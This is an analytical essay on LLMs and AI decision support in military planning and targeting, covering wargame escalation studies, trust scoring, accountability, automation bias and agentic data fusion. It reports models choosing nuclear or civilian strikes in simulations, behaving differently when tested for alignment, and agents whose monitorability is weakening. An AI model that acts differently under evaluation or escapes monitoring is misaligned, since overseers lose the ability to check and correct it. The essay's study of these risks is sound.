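A model gave the same answer in all five runs on 43 percent of the escalation prompts. The figure was 72 percent for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 25 percent for DeepSeek-V3.2. On 24 percent of the prompts, a model chose a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others.

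Five identical answers is a demanding standard, because a model that picked one option 80 percent of the time and another 20 percent would meet it on only about a third of prompts, despite having a clear preference. At least four of the five answers matched on 67 percent of the escalation prompts. Still, two officers who separately put the same question to a model with an 80–20 split would receive different recommendations 32 percent of the time. If each asked only once, neither would know that the model often gave another answer.

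A consistent model can still be unsafe. Gemini was the most consistent of the eight models on escalation and chose no escalation most often, in 58 percent of its answers, but it also chose nuclear use most often, in 1.9 percent. Restraint in a crisis didn't carry over to other subjects. Claude Sonnet 4.5 never chose nuclear use, but it declined to cooperate on arms control more often than five of the other seven models. A procurement office couldn't reliably judge either model cautious from one kind of test.

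The models' choices depended heavily on which country they were advising. On average, they chose a nuclear option in 31 percent of answers for North Korea, 20 percent for Pakistan and 10 percent for the United States. The added sentences, which warned of a threat to the country's survival and mentioned a possible nuclear strike, had a smaller effect, raising the rate by at most about eight percentage points. The increase was statistically significant for only three of the models.

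These differences may reflect countries' actual policies rather than bias. Pakistan threatens early nuclear use to deter a conventional attack, and a quarter of sampled answers about China cited its policy of not using nuclear weapons first. But earlier studies, which Jensen and colleagues summarize, suggest that models don't treat countries neutrally. One, based on UN Security Council records, found that models generally favored Western countries and disfavored Russia. Another found that foreign policy recommendations varied widely between models and with the country being advised. Language can also matter, since some models recommended a nuclear strike far less often when told to reason in Japanese instead of English.

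Suppose a staff asks an LLM to play the enemy in a war game. The enemy's name should affect the model's moves, because real armed forces have different doctrines. But the staff can't easily tell whether a move reflects the enemy's doctrine or a stereotype in the training data. The staff could rerun the game with the name removed and the doctrine written out. If the moves then changed greatly, the staff would know that the name had influenced the model.

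Multiple-choice tests can also make models look less nuanced than they are. When the researchers reran some prompts with "None of the above" as an option, models chose it in 19 percent of answers on escalation and 39 percent on the other subjects. On arms control, they chose it 14 times out of 24, each time proposing conditional cooperation. Staff using an LLM would usually let it write such an answer.

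### How human players differed

Unlike the studies by Drinkall, Payne, and Jensen and colleagues, *Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth and colleagues, 2024) compared LLMs' choices with people's. It used a wargame with no nuclear options, about a crisis between the United States and China. The players were 214 national-security experts working in teams, and the researchers had LLMs simulate the same teams.

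The experts and the models broadly agreed at a high level but differed on individual actions. Payne describes the models as significantly more aggressive than the experts and very sensitive to how the scenario was framed. Jensen and colleagues write more cautiously that the models' responses "can be more aggressive". Drinkall notes that the two groups also differed in how readily they suggested using autonomous weapons.

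The people also differed from one another in ways the models failed to reproduce. Telling a model that its players were pacifists, or aggressive sociopaths, made no significant difference to its choices. An LLM with this weakness would be a poor stand-in for a particular enemy commander. However, these models were from the GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 generation, and the newer models in Payne's games described each opponent differently and mostly accurately.

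Jensen and colleagues left out a human comparison because experts can disagree starkly, so a fair baseline would need answers from a wide range of people. Such a baseline wouldn't show which answers are right, but without one nobody can tell whether 43 percent agreement is worse than a group of officers would manage if they faced the same crisis five times.

### From simulated leaders to a staff assistant

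In these simulations, the models do the commander's job, choosing for a whole country, and nobody asks them follow-up questions or rejects their advice. A staff assistant might only list the enemy's options or draft one of several plans, which officers would then change. Researchers would have to compare officers' final choices with and without the assistant to learn whether it makes decisions worse.

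The rates at which models choose violent actions in simulations therefore don't predict the rates in a real headquarters. A menu with fewer strikes or a game that rewarded compromise would probably have lowered them. Comparisons within one simulation are more informative. Drinkall's three models faced the same prompts and menu, so a buyer can conclude from the difference between 0.90 and 3.47 civilian strikes per run that the choice of model matters. It is also informative when a model gives different answers to the same situation.

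A finished military product may also behave differently from the model inside it because the developer adds instructions, documents and tools. Jensen and colleagues recommend testing each configuration separately. Models may behave differently because they are being tested, as the title of *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment* (2026) suggests. Good test scores would then be less reassuring.

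A relevant test would use the assistant as installed, on ordinary staff questions. Testers would repeat and reword each question, add and remove deadlines, and include long sessions as well as single requests. They would give officers the same questions. They would also check for excessive caution, since an assistant that always predicts enemy restraint could lead to deaths too.

### Scoring models for military trustworthiness

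Commanders might prefer a simple rating that shows which model to trust, and *Trust but Verify* (Perry, 2026), a paper by a US Air Force officer, proposes a way to produce one. The method treats an LLM somewhat like a junior lieutenant, to be judged on character, competence and control. Character covers ethics, fairness and safety. Competence covers truthfulness, privacy, and reliability with messy or unfamiliar inputs. Control means that people can understand a model's output and trace who and what produced it.

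Perry gives each test a weight for its military importance. The highest, 1.5, goes to factual knowledge and to correcting false statements in a user's question. Explicit ethical reasoning and resistance to hallucination each get 1.4. Privacy gets the lowest, 0.8, on the grounds that secure military networks already provide some protection. The weights are Perry's judgments, supported by arguments and historical examples rather than data on which failures have harmed real operations.

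The scores come from TrustLLM, a general benchmark published in 2024, and cover models such as GPT-4, Llama 2 and PaLM 2. Perry compares the models' rankings on each test, gives more attention to the heavily weighted tests, and names the OpenAI and Meta models as the strongest candidates. Perry did not multiply the scores by the weights because the tests use scales that can't easily be combined. Rankings don't show how far apart two models are, so first and second place could be nearly equal. TrustLLM doesn't measure control, so Perry proposes two new measures for it and recommends that people assess it by judgment until those exist.

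The assessment is most useful as a list of qualities to check. It separates problems that would be lost in a single overall score, and it shows that a model can be strong on facts and weak on ethics. But it doesn't predict how a model will behave when choosing targets. Meta's Llama 2 models did well in Perry's comparison, while the later Llama 3.1 chose civilian targets in two-thirds of Drinkall's runs. The models and tests differ, so the results don't contradict each other, but a buyer who had relied on Meta's good ranking would have had no warning of the later model's choices. Perry recommends that the military also test LLMs in simulations of every phase of planning, with the incomplete and confusing information that staffs have in war.

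## Why keep most decisions with people, and would better models change that?

A model could pass every test Perry recommends without settling what the commander should want. In *Prediction and Judgment*, Goldfarb and Lindsay (2022) base their case for human decisions on this limit. They argue that AI makes people more important in war, because easier prediction makes good data and clear judgment more valuable.

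### Prediction and judgment

Goldfarb and Lindsay's *Artificial Intelligence in War* (2020) makes an earlier version of the argument. It divides a decision into data, prediction, judgment and action. Prediction means filling in missing information, so it covers recognizing a truck in a photograph as well as forecasting where the truck will go. Judgment means deciding how much each possible outcome matters. When something becomes easier to get, people want more of whatever they use with it, as cheaper bread increases the demand for butter. Machine learning has made predictions easier to get, and most predictions need someone to decide what to do about them, so the demand for judgment rises.

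Suppose a rocket launcher is parked beside a market, within range of a friendly outpost, and software's predictions about it are as good as they can be. A strike now will destroy the launcher and kill three civilians. If the commander waits twenty minutes, the market will be empty, but there is a 40 percent chance that the launcher will fire first and kill five soldiers. Waiting therefore leads to 0.4 × 5 = 2 soldiers' deaths on average. By the commander's own standard, striking now does less harm if a civilian's death has less than two-thirds the weight of a soldier's. A commander who weighs the deaths equally will wait, and one who gives a civilian's death half the weight will strike.

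Better predictions can change the answer. If the launcher were 80 percent likely to fire, an average of four soldiers would die if the commander waited, and the first commander would lean toward striking too. If the market had already closed, *w* wouldn't matter. But no sensor can measure *w*, and IHL sets only an outer limit by prohibiting excessive harm. Real decisions involve more than two kinds of harm, and the Joint Chiefs of Staff forbid settling them by arithmetic alone. The law also leaves people free to spare a lawful target. *Horizon Scan of Emerging Issues* describes how George Orwell, fighting in the Spanish Civil War, declined to shoot an enemy soldier he had caught in an undignified moment.

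A commander can sometimes fix *w* in advance. Goldfarb and Lindsay accept that one human judgment can govern many automated decisions if people can define precisely when to take an action. Their table of work suited to AI depends on that condition and on the supply of data.

| | Plentiful data | Sparse data |
|---|---|---|
| Judgment that people can define in advance | Automate, as in logistics and administration | Risky to automate, because of targeting errors |
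| Difficult judgment | Combine people and machines, as in intelligence and planning | Leave to people, as in strategy and command |

Fixed judgments go wrong when the measure stops matching the goal. Gallitelli (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Military Decision-Making Process*, gives the example of the Vietnam War, when the Pentagon measured progress by counting enemy dead. Units inflated the count to please their superiors, and only 2 percent of American commanders in a later study considered the count an effective measure. People made that mistake without AI, but software would have pursued the same measure faster and with less questioning.

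Goldfarb and Lindsay show why judgment will be in demand, but not that people judge well. They cite a large psychological literature on why people often judge badly. They wrote their 2020 essay before staffs could ask an LLM to recommend a plan. The models' simulated target choices suggest that such a recommendation implies some value of *w*, which nobody with authority over the operation has approved.

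### Situations without precedent

*We'll never have a model of an AI major-general* (Hunter and Bowen, 2023) makes the stronger claim that machine learning cannot do the kind of reasoning command requires, however much data or computing power it has.

Hunter and Bowen argue that machine learning only performs induction, while war requires abduction. Induction generalizes from past cases. If enemy units have usually gone silent on the radio before attacking, a silent unit will probably attack. Abduction looks for the best explanation of an observation. The silent unit may be about to attack, but it may also have withdrawn, lost its generator or discovered that someone was listening. Hunter and Bowen make an exception for work with clear rules, such as Aegis missile defense, according to The Daily Beast's *The Military's Recruitment of AI Has Already Begun*.

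They also call war logically "undecidable". In mathematics, a problem is undecidable if no procedure can solve every instance of it, and they cite a proof that the card game *Magic: The Gathering* is undecidable. But people play *Magic* well without being able to solve every position, and software could too. Undecidability rules out a perfect commander, human or machine, but it doesn't show whether an imperfect human or an imperfect machine would be better.

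The claim about abduction is easier to test. In *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning* (Arthur, 2026), 120 people read the beginnings and endings of short everyday stories and chose which of two explanations better connected them. They were right 78.8 percent of the time. People scored 48.7 percent, no better than guessing, on the puzzles that at least three-quarters of the eight AI models got wrong, and 84.6 percent on those that at least three-quarters got right. If the models were incapable of abduction, they would be unlikely to struggle with the same puzzles as people. *What Kind of Reasoning (if any) is an LLM actually doing?* (2025) describes such results as only the appearance of abduction. But a commander mainly needs to know whether the explanation is right and when the method fails.

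Choosing between two finished explanations is easier than writing one. *AbductionBench* (Salimi, Doagoye Tehrani and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on stories from the same collection. The models averaged about 84 percent when they chose an explanation and 38 percent when they wrote one.

In the test closest to intelligence work, models had to name the group behind a series of cyberattacks. They received 15 to 25 pieces of evidence over four to six turns and named a suspect after each turn. In 78.5 percent of 400 runs, the model named the same group after every turn, but only 79 of the 400 runs ended with the correct group. By these counts, at least 242 runs kept the same wrong answer throughout, and only seven moved from a wrong first answer to a right final one. In other tests, where models chose their own questions or checks, the share that were relevant fell as the session went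 on.

These results probably understate what the best systems of late 2026 can do, because the researchers left out the strongest models and ran the others with built-in reasoning off or at its minimum. They also did not compare the models with people. Scores in the cyberattack test ranged from zero to 44 percent, so ability varies greatly between models and could keep improving. The evidence supports Hunter and Bowen's warning about current tools better than their claim that the weakness is permanent.

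A narrower version of their argument holds for situations without precedent. Testers have no comparable cases from which to calculate either the model's error rate or the commander's, so keeping such a decision with a person needs a reason other than proven accuracy.

### Who answers for a mistake

One reason to keep most decisions with people is that they can be held responsible. Investigators can question a commander who orders a wrongful strike, superiors can remove them, and a court can imprison them. Articles 86 and 87 of Additional Protocol I also make commanders answerable for failing to prevent or report violations by their subordinates. Commanders who may have to explain a decision have a reason to check it first. Developers can retrain or delete a model, but it has no career or liberty to lose. It can generate reasons for its answer, but, as Arthur notes, those reasons may not reflect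 the computation that produced the answer.

A 2026 article on The Cove, an Australian Army site for professional discussion, describes how hard this responsibility could be to carry. In its example, a coalition partner's model recommends a target, and an Australian commander has ninety seconds to approve it. The commander did not build or review the model and cannot fully audit it. Blaming the commander for an error would be legally simple, but the commander would have had little chance of finding it.

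Supporters of delegation reply that responsibility could fall on the commander who switches the system on, the official who approves it or the company that builds it. States already answer for what their armed forces do, and officers who order minefields answer for where they put them. Assigning responsibility this way could even improve accountability, because an official deciding whether a known error rate is acceptable has months to study the evidence.

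The reply works best for failures that the official could foresee, such as a classifier's poor performance in snow. It works less well for a particular strike, because someone who approved the classifier two years earlier knew nothing about the street, the water deliveries or the purpose of the attack. Criminal courts usually require proof of intent, knowledge or recklessness. When a developer, a tester, a procurement official and a commander are all involved, each can also blame another. *Applications of human-machine collaborative decision-making*, a research review, finds that the unclear boundary between recommending and acting creates gaps in accountability that current military doctrine doesn't close.

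Human accountability is also weaker in practice than in principle. After American bombs hit the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999, the CIA disciplined seven people and dismissed one. After the 2015 attack on the Kunduz hospital, the US military disciplined 16 people, none of whom faced criminal charges. A sensible arrangement would hold officials accountable for the system's known limits and a commander accountable for each use. The commander would need enough time and information to refuse.

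### The case for delegating more

People are sometimes too slow to approve each interception. A missile flying at three times the speed of sound covers about a kilometer each second. If a ship's radar first detects ten of them 30 kilometers away, the crew has about half a minute. At five seconds per approval, an officer would approve the last interception after 50 seconds, about 20 seconds after the missiles arrived, so automation is the only practical defense. Large groups of drones can overwhelm a crew in the same way, even though they fly more slowly. Jamming raises a harder problem, because a drone that has lost contact with its operator must either act alone or give up its mission.

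Supporters also point to what enemies may do. In Task & Purpose's *AI is meant to speed up 'kill chain,' not control it*, retired general Ross Coffman said that China, Russia, North Korea and Iran aim to replace people with AI. Coffman's example was a weapon that fires automatically when its sensor detects movement. A force that waits for human approval could lose to one that doesn't. That risk is a good reason to build faster defenses, but a weaker reason to copy such a weapon, which would also fire at civilians and friendly troops.

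The United States is preparing to use many more autonomous systems. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that the new command is due to reach initial capability by October 1, 2027. The memo covers the command's leadership, legal authorities and mission to build large numbers of cheap unmanned systems, while other policies cover the approval of strikes.

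Faster decisions may matter less to a whole war than to a single engagement. *War Is from Mars, AI Is from Venus* (2023) observes that armed forces have become more dependent on information systems while suffering more coordination problems and more frustrating, protracted conflicts. The stalemate with Iran fits that pattern. But the paper's joke that war at machine speed is "just 10 years away, and it always will be" looks dated given the number of targets struck in Iran in 2026.

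Another argument is that software doesn't get tired, frightened or angry, as people do. The roboticist Ronald Arkin has long argued that a machine with no need to protect itself could hold its fire when a frightened soldier would shoot. Staffs also have too few people for the work. Joseph Votel, who led US Central Command from 2016 to 2019, told Task & Purpose that a shortage of analysts often left information unused, and he favors using AI to help select targets. But emotion can also restrain people, as it restrained Orwell. In Payne's games, a model that had no fear made much more aggressive choices when there was a deadline.

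The strongest evidence for delegation comes from errors that people made without AI. In the Belgrade case, an intelligence officer estimated the location of a Yugoslav arms agency from the address numbers on nearby parallel streets. The method was unsuitable for aiming bombs, and the officer picked the wrong building. Better software might have flagged the method, but if it had used the same outdated databases, it would also have failed to identify the building as an embassy.

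The Kunduz attack is a clearer example. American and Afghan forces on the ground had been fighting for nearly five days when they called for air support. About a minute before the gunship fired, its crew sent their headquarters the coordinates of the building they were about to attack, which was the hospital. The headquarters had the no-strike list, but nobody noticed the match. An automatic check there could have blocked the attack until someone resolved the discrepancy.

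Kunduz is therefore a reason to let software stop an attack but not start one. A mistaken strike can't be undone, but a commander could override a mistaken block. The override would need to be quick, because delay may endanger troops who need support.

### What better models would change

Only some of the reasons for keeping decisions with people depend on how good the models are.

| Reason to keep a decision with people | Would a better model remove it? |
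|---|---|
| Models misidentify objects and misread reports | Largely, in conditions that testers can reproduce |
| Models keep a first explanation despite new evidence | Probably, since models already differ greatly |
| Information is missing, late or deliberately false | Partly, since someone must still collect it and enemies will adapt |
| Developers can't guarantee a model's behavior | Not through greater ability alone |
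| Someone must choose how much harm is acceptable | No, though a model could predict a commander's choice |
| Someone must have authority to use force | No, because authority comes from law |
| Someone must answer for the result | No, though the law could change who that is |

The third row shows why some observers expect better technology to help only a little. *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Surprise* (Brenner, 2026) predicts that AI will improve short-term political forecasting but won't eliminate strategic surprise, partly because secrecy, legal limits and enemy deception will keep necessary data out of reach.

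The distinction between prediction and judgment is hardest to maintain when the choice is how much harm to accept. A future model might infer *w* from a commander's past decisions and predict the next decision correctly 99 times out of 100. Its prediction would be useful advice, but the commander might have changed priorities that morning, and the one error could come in a case where the commander would have refused. A commander who let the model act on its prediction would be choosing to delegate and would have to answer for that choice.

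More accurate models could also create a duty to use them, because attackers must do everything feasible to verify a target. If software could identify hospitals far more reliably than a tired crew, a commander who ignored it would have trouble defending that choice. The commander would have to use the software's prediction but would not have to let the software decide whether to attack.

Progress on the fourth row has been much slower than progress on ability. The UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, had studied more than 30 advanced systems by late 2025, and its *Frontier AI Trends Report* describes "an extraordinary pace of development". *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), from the same institute, reports that developers still can't guarantee that AI agents will always behave as intended. Many of the properties that let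 people monitor these agents are weakening, some faster than the institute expected.

The evaluation group METR reached a related conclusion in October 2026, when it reviewed part of Anthropic's latest risk report. METR tended to agree that the company's models posed a low risk of catastrophe through unintended behavior, mainly because the models weren't capable enough to cause one. That reason weakens as models improve, and METR had less confidence in the safeguards.

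These findings concern general-purpose models, and a military version may have tighter controls. They still matter for responsibility, because a commander can't properly answer for a system that nobody can examine. Winter (2026) argues in *Suspicious Minds* that AI developers must not make their systems more capable in ways that make them harder for people to scrutinize.

### Evidence for moving a decision to a machine

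A convincing case for delegating to a machine would cover one kind of decision under stated conditions, such as intercepting missiles that approach a ship in open water. Someone with authority would have to define in advance what the machine should protect, what it may destroy and when it must stop. If people can't write those rules without leaving important cases to be settled later, they still have part of the decision to make.

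Testers would then compare the machine with trained people who had the same information and time. For plans and recommendations, *From Reliability to Fit* argues that testing the model alone isn't enough, because the important thing is how well the people and the machine adapt together. The comparison should also use the number of decisions expected in war. People who misidentify 4 percent of 1,000 targets make 40 errors, while a machine that misidentifies only 2 percent but lets the force attack 5,000 targets makes 100.

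Showing that serious errors are rare takes many trials. If a system's true error rate is *p*, its chance of completing *n* independent trials without an error is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. That chance is 5 percent when *p* is about 3/*n*, so testers would need about 3,000 trials without a serious error to be 95 percent confident that the rate was below one in 1,000. The trials would also have to resemble real operations and include attempts at deception. Goldfarb and Lindsay point out that an enemy who faces good predictions will try to change the problem.

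A model update could make those results obsolete. The Cove article proposes that Australia consider a new legal review whenever developers update, retrain or replace the model in a decision-support system. The tests would also need to be repeated after each change. This would be difficult to reconcile with the House draft's goal of offering new models within 30 days of their release.

Some decisions could meet this standard soon or meet it already. Software can reorder ammunition when stocks fall below a set level, because a mistake usually does little harm and a person can correct it. Missile defense far out at sea has a clear goal and few civilians nearby. A program that holds fire when coordinates match the no-strike list follows a rule people have already made. But the military value of striking a truck in a town changes with the plan, so even a classifier that never made a mistake wouldn't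 be qualified to order that strike.

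## Does human approval catch the machine's mistakes?

Leaving the final order with a person protects civilians from a wrong recommendation only if that person notices the mistake. Pilots, doctors and air-defense crews have worked for decades with software that is usually right, and they sometimes follow it when it is wrong.

### Why supervisors miss errors

Automation bias leads to two kinds of error. In a commission error, a person follows wrong advice, as the commander did when he approved the strike on the water tanker. In an omission error, a person fails to act because the software gave no alert, as when an analyst never looks at the unmarked hours of drone film. People also make the opposite mistake, called algorithm aversion, when they reject good advice because it comes from a machine. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) gives the example of the USS Vincennes,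 an American cruiser whose crew shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988 after disregarding correct information from its Aegis system.

*When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) summarizes a 2010 review by Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey, which traces automation bias to how people divide their attention. An officer with four tasks focuses on the ones that seem to need the most attention, and software that has been right all week seems to need little. People therefore skip independent checks most often when they are busiest. An LLM may add to the problem because its fluent explanations make its advice more credible. A classifier gives only a label and a score, but an LLM can add three sentences on why a missile launcher would be parked on a particular street, and they would sound just as plausible if the vehicle were actually a water tanker.

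Better software can make reviewers less alert. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review of experiments in which people missed more mistakes with a consistently accurate aid than with one whose accuracy varied. Even so, fewer errors may get through with the better software. If an aid is wrong once in 100 recommendations and the reviewer catches nothing, one error gets through, whereas if it is wrong ten times and the reviewer catches 80 percent, two do. But a commander who measures how well reviewers perform with a poor system can't assume that they will be as vigilant with a good one.

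People who only supervise also lose track of the situation. In a 1995 experiment on navigation decisions, Mica Endsley and Esin Kiris found that people who had relied on an automated system understood the situation less well and took longer to decide when the system failed. They attributed this mainly to people passively receiving answers instead of working them out. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) describes a military case from 2003, when errors in the Patriot air-defense system's automated tracking and identification contributed to two accidents that killed three people. The units had routinely defaulted to the automatic settings.

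Cognitive offloading means leaving mental work to a tool. This is usually harmless when the tool is right, as with a calculator, but a reviewer who leaves the whole analysis to the tool has nothing to compare the result with. In a 2025 survey of 319 people who used generative AI at work, Hao-Ping Lee and colleagues found that those with more confidence in the AI reported less critical thinking. Self-reports are weak evidence, but a study of doctors' actual performance raises a similar concern. Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues (2025) examined colonoscopies performed without AI at four Polish centers, before and after the centers began using AI for other patients. The share in which doctors found at least one potentially precancerous growth fell from 28.4 to 22.4 percent. Other changes at the centers may have contributed, but a staff officer who hasn't prepared an estimate by hand for a year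 could plausibly lose skill similarly.

### Two experiments on identifying aircraft

Horowitz and Kahn tested about 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants learned to tell their own military's aircraft from an enemy's by the shape of the wings and tail, and practiced on five pictures. They then classified ten more, with parts of the aircraft hidden and 7 or 10 seconds for each. In most rounds, an AI algorithm or a human analyst then recommended an answer, and participants could keep or change their first answer. The researchers randomly varied whether the advice was right and whether they described its source as extensively tested or still in testing.

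Participants changed their answers in 23 percent of the rounds in which they received advice. When the advice came from AI, the estimated chance that they would change their answer was 20 percent for people with the least background in AI, 25 percent for those with a moderate amount and 16 percent for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn conclude that a little knowledge makes people overconfident in AI, while more knowledge corrects this.

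But changing an answer can also correct a mistake. Participants averaged 2.65 correct answers out of five during practice, barely better than guessing, so many had good reason to take advice. Among those who did poorly during practice, the share of changed answers that went from wrong to right rose from about half to nearly 70 percent as their background in AI increased. This is better evidence that knowing about AI helps people use it well.

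In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. They compared the cadets with 702 participants from the earlier study who were 25 or younger and had attended university. The main analysis covers the easier rounds, in which a careful participant could see the right answer.

| Measure | Cadets | Comparable public |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers in practice | 77% | 52% |
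| Trials in which people switched to the AI's wrong answer | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| Adjusted rate of following the AI when it was wrong | 8.3% | 18.2% |
| Trials coded as rejecting the AI's correct answer | 44.4% | 45.1% |

The cadets followed wrong advice less than half as often as the public did, even after the researchers adjusted for practice scores, trust in AI and AI background. Military education may be the reason, but the cadets also took the test three years later than the public, so the study can't isolate the effect of education.

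The last row may exaggerate how much more often people reject good advice than accept bad advice. If 236 cadets each completed five easy rounds and received AI advice in 44 percent of them, they had about 519 such trials, almost exactly the 516 in the analysis. The 44.4 percent therefore appears to include many cadets who kept a right answer that the AI confirmed. Kahn and colleagues caution that their measure can't separate distrust of the AI from confidence in a first answer.

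Cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when the researchers described the source as extensively tested. Kahn and colleagues interpret this as well-calibrated trust. In the experiment, however, advice described this way was no more likely to be right. A vendor's assurances could affect a military staff in the same way.

The design also helped participants by having them answer before they saw the advice, so they always had something to compare it with. An officer who approves strike requests usually sees the machine's answer first. The advice was only a recommended label, without an LLM's explanation, and the experiments could not detect omission errors.

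### An invented example: reviewing 1,000 targets

In this example with invented numbers, software sends a headquarters 1,000 recommended targets, 50 of which are wrong. Reviewers who spend ten minutes on each target can open the original reports and call a unit, and they catch 80 percent of the errors. If they spend 20 seconds on each, they can only read the summary, and they catch 20 percent.

| | Ten minutes each | Twenty seconds each |
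|---|---|---|
| Total review time | About 167 hours | About 5.6 hours |
| Errors caught | 40 | 10 |
| Errors approved | 10 | 40 |

A person reviewed every target in both cases, so an inspector checking compliance with a human-in-the-loop rule would find every approval in place, even though the quick review let through four times as many errors.

Even if nobody abolishes the slower review, reviewers will open fewer of the original reports if a commander asks for the list by noon or praises the section that clears the most targets. CIGI's *When Algorithms Accelerate War, What Happens to Human Judgment?* warns that judgment becomes procedural when armed forces associate success with speed and scale. Reviewers may also be given more recommendations to fill the time saved. At 20 seconds each, they could get through 30,000 in 167 hours. If 5 percent of those were wrong and reviewers caught one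 error in five, 1,200 errors would pass.

The example's scale is realistic. According to Opinio Juris' *Testing the Limits* (2026), the United States credits AI-DSS with generating roughly 1,000 targets a day in Iran. Reviewing each for ten minutes would take 21 people working eight-hour shifts. A major command could probably find that many, though they would need enough training and access to check a target properly. The 20-second figure matches the review time that Israeli officers reported for Lavender, although Kahn and colleagues consider early reports of decisions made in seconds "likely incorrect". The catch rates are the most uncertain part of the example, because armed forces haven't published any.

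### How speed and scale affect legal judgment

International humanitarian law requires attackers to verify targets and weigh civilian harm, and an officer can't do either by signing a form. In *AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems in the Joint Targeting Cycle* (*International Law Studies*, 2025), Dorsey and Bo reject the assumption that AI decision-support systems are harmless because they only assist people. Using the reported Israeli systems as a case study, they argue that the software now takes part in identifying, selecting and nominating targets, and can limit or even exclude meaningful human involvement in decisions with legal consequences.

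A major concern is the combination of speed, scale, system error and cognitive bias. A misread image may do no harm if an analyst has an hour to check three targets. With 300 targets, the analyst has less time for each and is more likely to rely on the software, which will also have made more mistakes. The analyst may then treat the software's output as the verification that the law requires, even though the output itself needs verifying. *AI Decision Support Systems*, by Rosen and Anderson-Samways, also warns that the recommendations are difficult to verify independently under time pressure.

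*The erosion of humane judgement in targeting* (2026) argues that over-reliance on computational models can displace the contextual judgment that proportionality requires, and may make civilian harm seem normal. Suppose an officer may approve any strike estimated to kill up to five civilians. A strike with an estimate of four passes that check even if the target is a launcher that no longer works. An officer with 20 seconds to decide is likely to compare the two numbers and approve the strike.

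The ICRC notes the opposing argument that faster and broader analysis can help commanders comply with the law and reduce the risk to civilians. That is plausible, but it depends on how the staff uses the time saved. If software cuts the time needed to collect reports on a target from an hour to five minutes, the staff can spend the other 55 minutes checking that target or collecting reports on eleven more. Dorsey and Bo's case study relies on reported practices, some of which Israel disputes, so it shows how AI-DSS could lead to violations but can't show how often they do.

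### When an agent chooses the evidence

The reviewers in the invented example could at least open the original reports if they had time. Davidovic (2026), a researcher at the Peace Research Institute Oslo, argues in *The End of Human Judgment in the Kill Chain?* that LLM agents threaten even this safeguard. The kill chain is the series of steps from finding a target to striking it. Davidovic is mainly concerned with data fusion, the step that combines reports from many sources into one picture. The four features that make agents useful for this work each take some judgment away from people.

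| Feature | What an agent might do while searching for a launcher | What a person no longer judges |
|---|---|---|
| Initiative | Send a second drone when the first image is unclear | When the evidence is sufficient, and when to ask a person |
| Interpretation | Treat a patrol's "small convoy" and a drone's four vehicles as the same group | What an ambiguous report means |
| Goal-directed behavior | Break the commander's order into smaller tasks and reorder them | What the commander's intent now requires |
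| Dynamic memory | Accept a weaker match because tree shade changed a vehicle's color last time | Which past cases are similar enough to rely on |

Davidovic sets a modest minimum for human control: someone's judgment must be a key part of the explanation for why the force struck one target and not another. That explanation usually lies in the data used to identify the target. If an agent selected and interpreted those data, the approving officer's judgment explains little. Davidovic compares the approving officer to a prosecutor who charges an innocent person because a police officer passed on the incriminating evidence but left out a video alibi. The police officer's omission is the main explanation for the wrongful charge.

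Davidovic also considers whether developers could supply the missing judgment through testing, or supervisors through live monitoring. Developers can't foresee in testing how an agent will reinterpret an order after hours of new observations. Supervisors can't follow that much processing without another AI tool, and they would then be judging whether the tool worked rather than whether the target was lawful.

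The argument applies only to some agents, and Davidovic knows of no public evidence that Anduril's Lattice, the best-known commercial system for this work, is built around an LLM agent. But in its January 2026 AI strategy, the Pentagon calls for agents "from campaign planning to kill chain execution", so the concern is plausible.

One reply is that armed forces can confine agents to the early, intelligence-gathering phase. An article in JUSTICE, a legal journal, defends Israel's use of AI partly on the ground that it is limited to this phase and followed by corroboration and legal review. This doesn't answer Davidovic, who argues that the early phase largely determines the result. A better answer is to limit what the agent can do in that phase. Ordinary software could require the agent to show every report that mentions the target, prevent it from lowering the standard of evidence, and stop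 it at fixed points until a person responds. Davidovic recommends guardrails of this kind, including parts of the control program that no LLM interprets. They would make an agent less flexible but let a reviewer see what it had left out.

A stronger reply is that staffs have always filtered what commanders see. The police officer in Davidovic's analogy is a human filter, and human filtering failed before the bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade. Nobody has shown that agents omit important facts more often than tired officers do. On accuracy alone, then, Davidovic goes too far in concluding that such agents can't be used justifiably under current or foreseeable conditions.

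Human filters still have advantages. A commander can ask an intelligence officer what was left out, and the officer may face discipline for hiding it. Staff sections with different training can also notice different problems, whereas many copies of one model may share a blind spot that an enemy can study. War on the Rocks (2026) describes Chinese exercises in which decoys drew strikes away from real forces, and warns that capable adversaries learn how automated prioritization works. When a staff misleads a commander, some person's judgment still explains the strike. That may not be true when an AI agent misleads the commander, so Davidovic's argument is most persuasive as an argument about responsibility.

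### DiNapoli's alternative to the "loop"

In *The End of the Loop*, US Army lawyer DiNapoli (2026) proposes that the Pentagon stop asking whether a person is in or on the loop, because the answer depends on where one draws the loop. A driver using adaptive cruise control, which adjusts a car's speed to the traffic, is in the loop for driving the car but on the loop for keeping a safe distance. The label also sets no minimum quality for the person's involvement, so it covers someone who presses a button whenever a light comes on.

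It also draws attention away from the people who built the system. In 2017 the destroyer USS John S. McCain collided with a tanker near Singapore, and ten sailors died. The Navy blamed the crew and charged the captain with homicide. Federal safety investigators later found that the design of the ship's new touch-screen steering system had made the crew's errors more likely, but no one responsible for the technology faced any known consequences.

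DiNapoli would instead require meaningful human control over AI in targeting, meaning that a person "maintains the ability to understand and shape its outcomes". People can exercise that control in design and testing, in operation or through supervision, and less control at one stage requires more at another. Three of the four earlier definitions that DiNapoli reviews also require that a person be able to intervene. DiNapoli omits this requirement because many states already use defensive weapons that don't always allow intervention.

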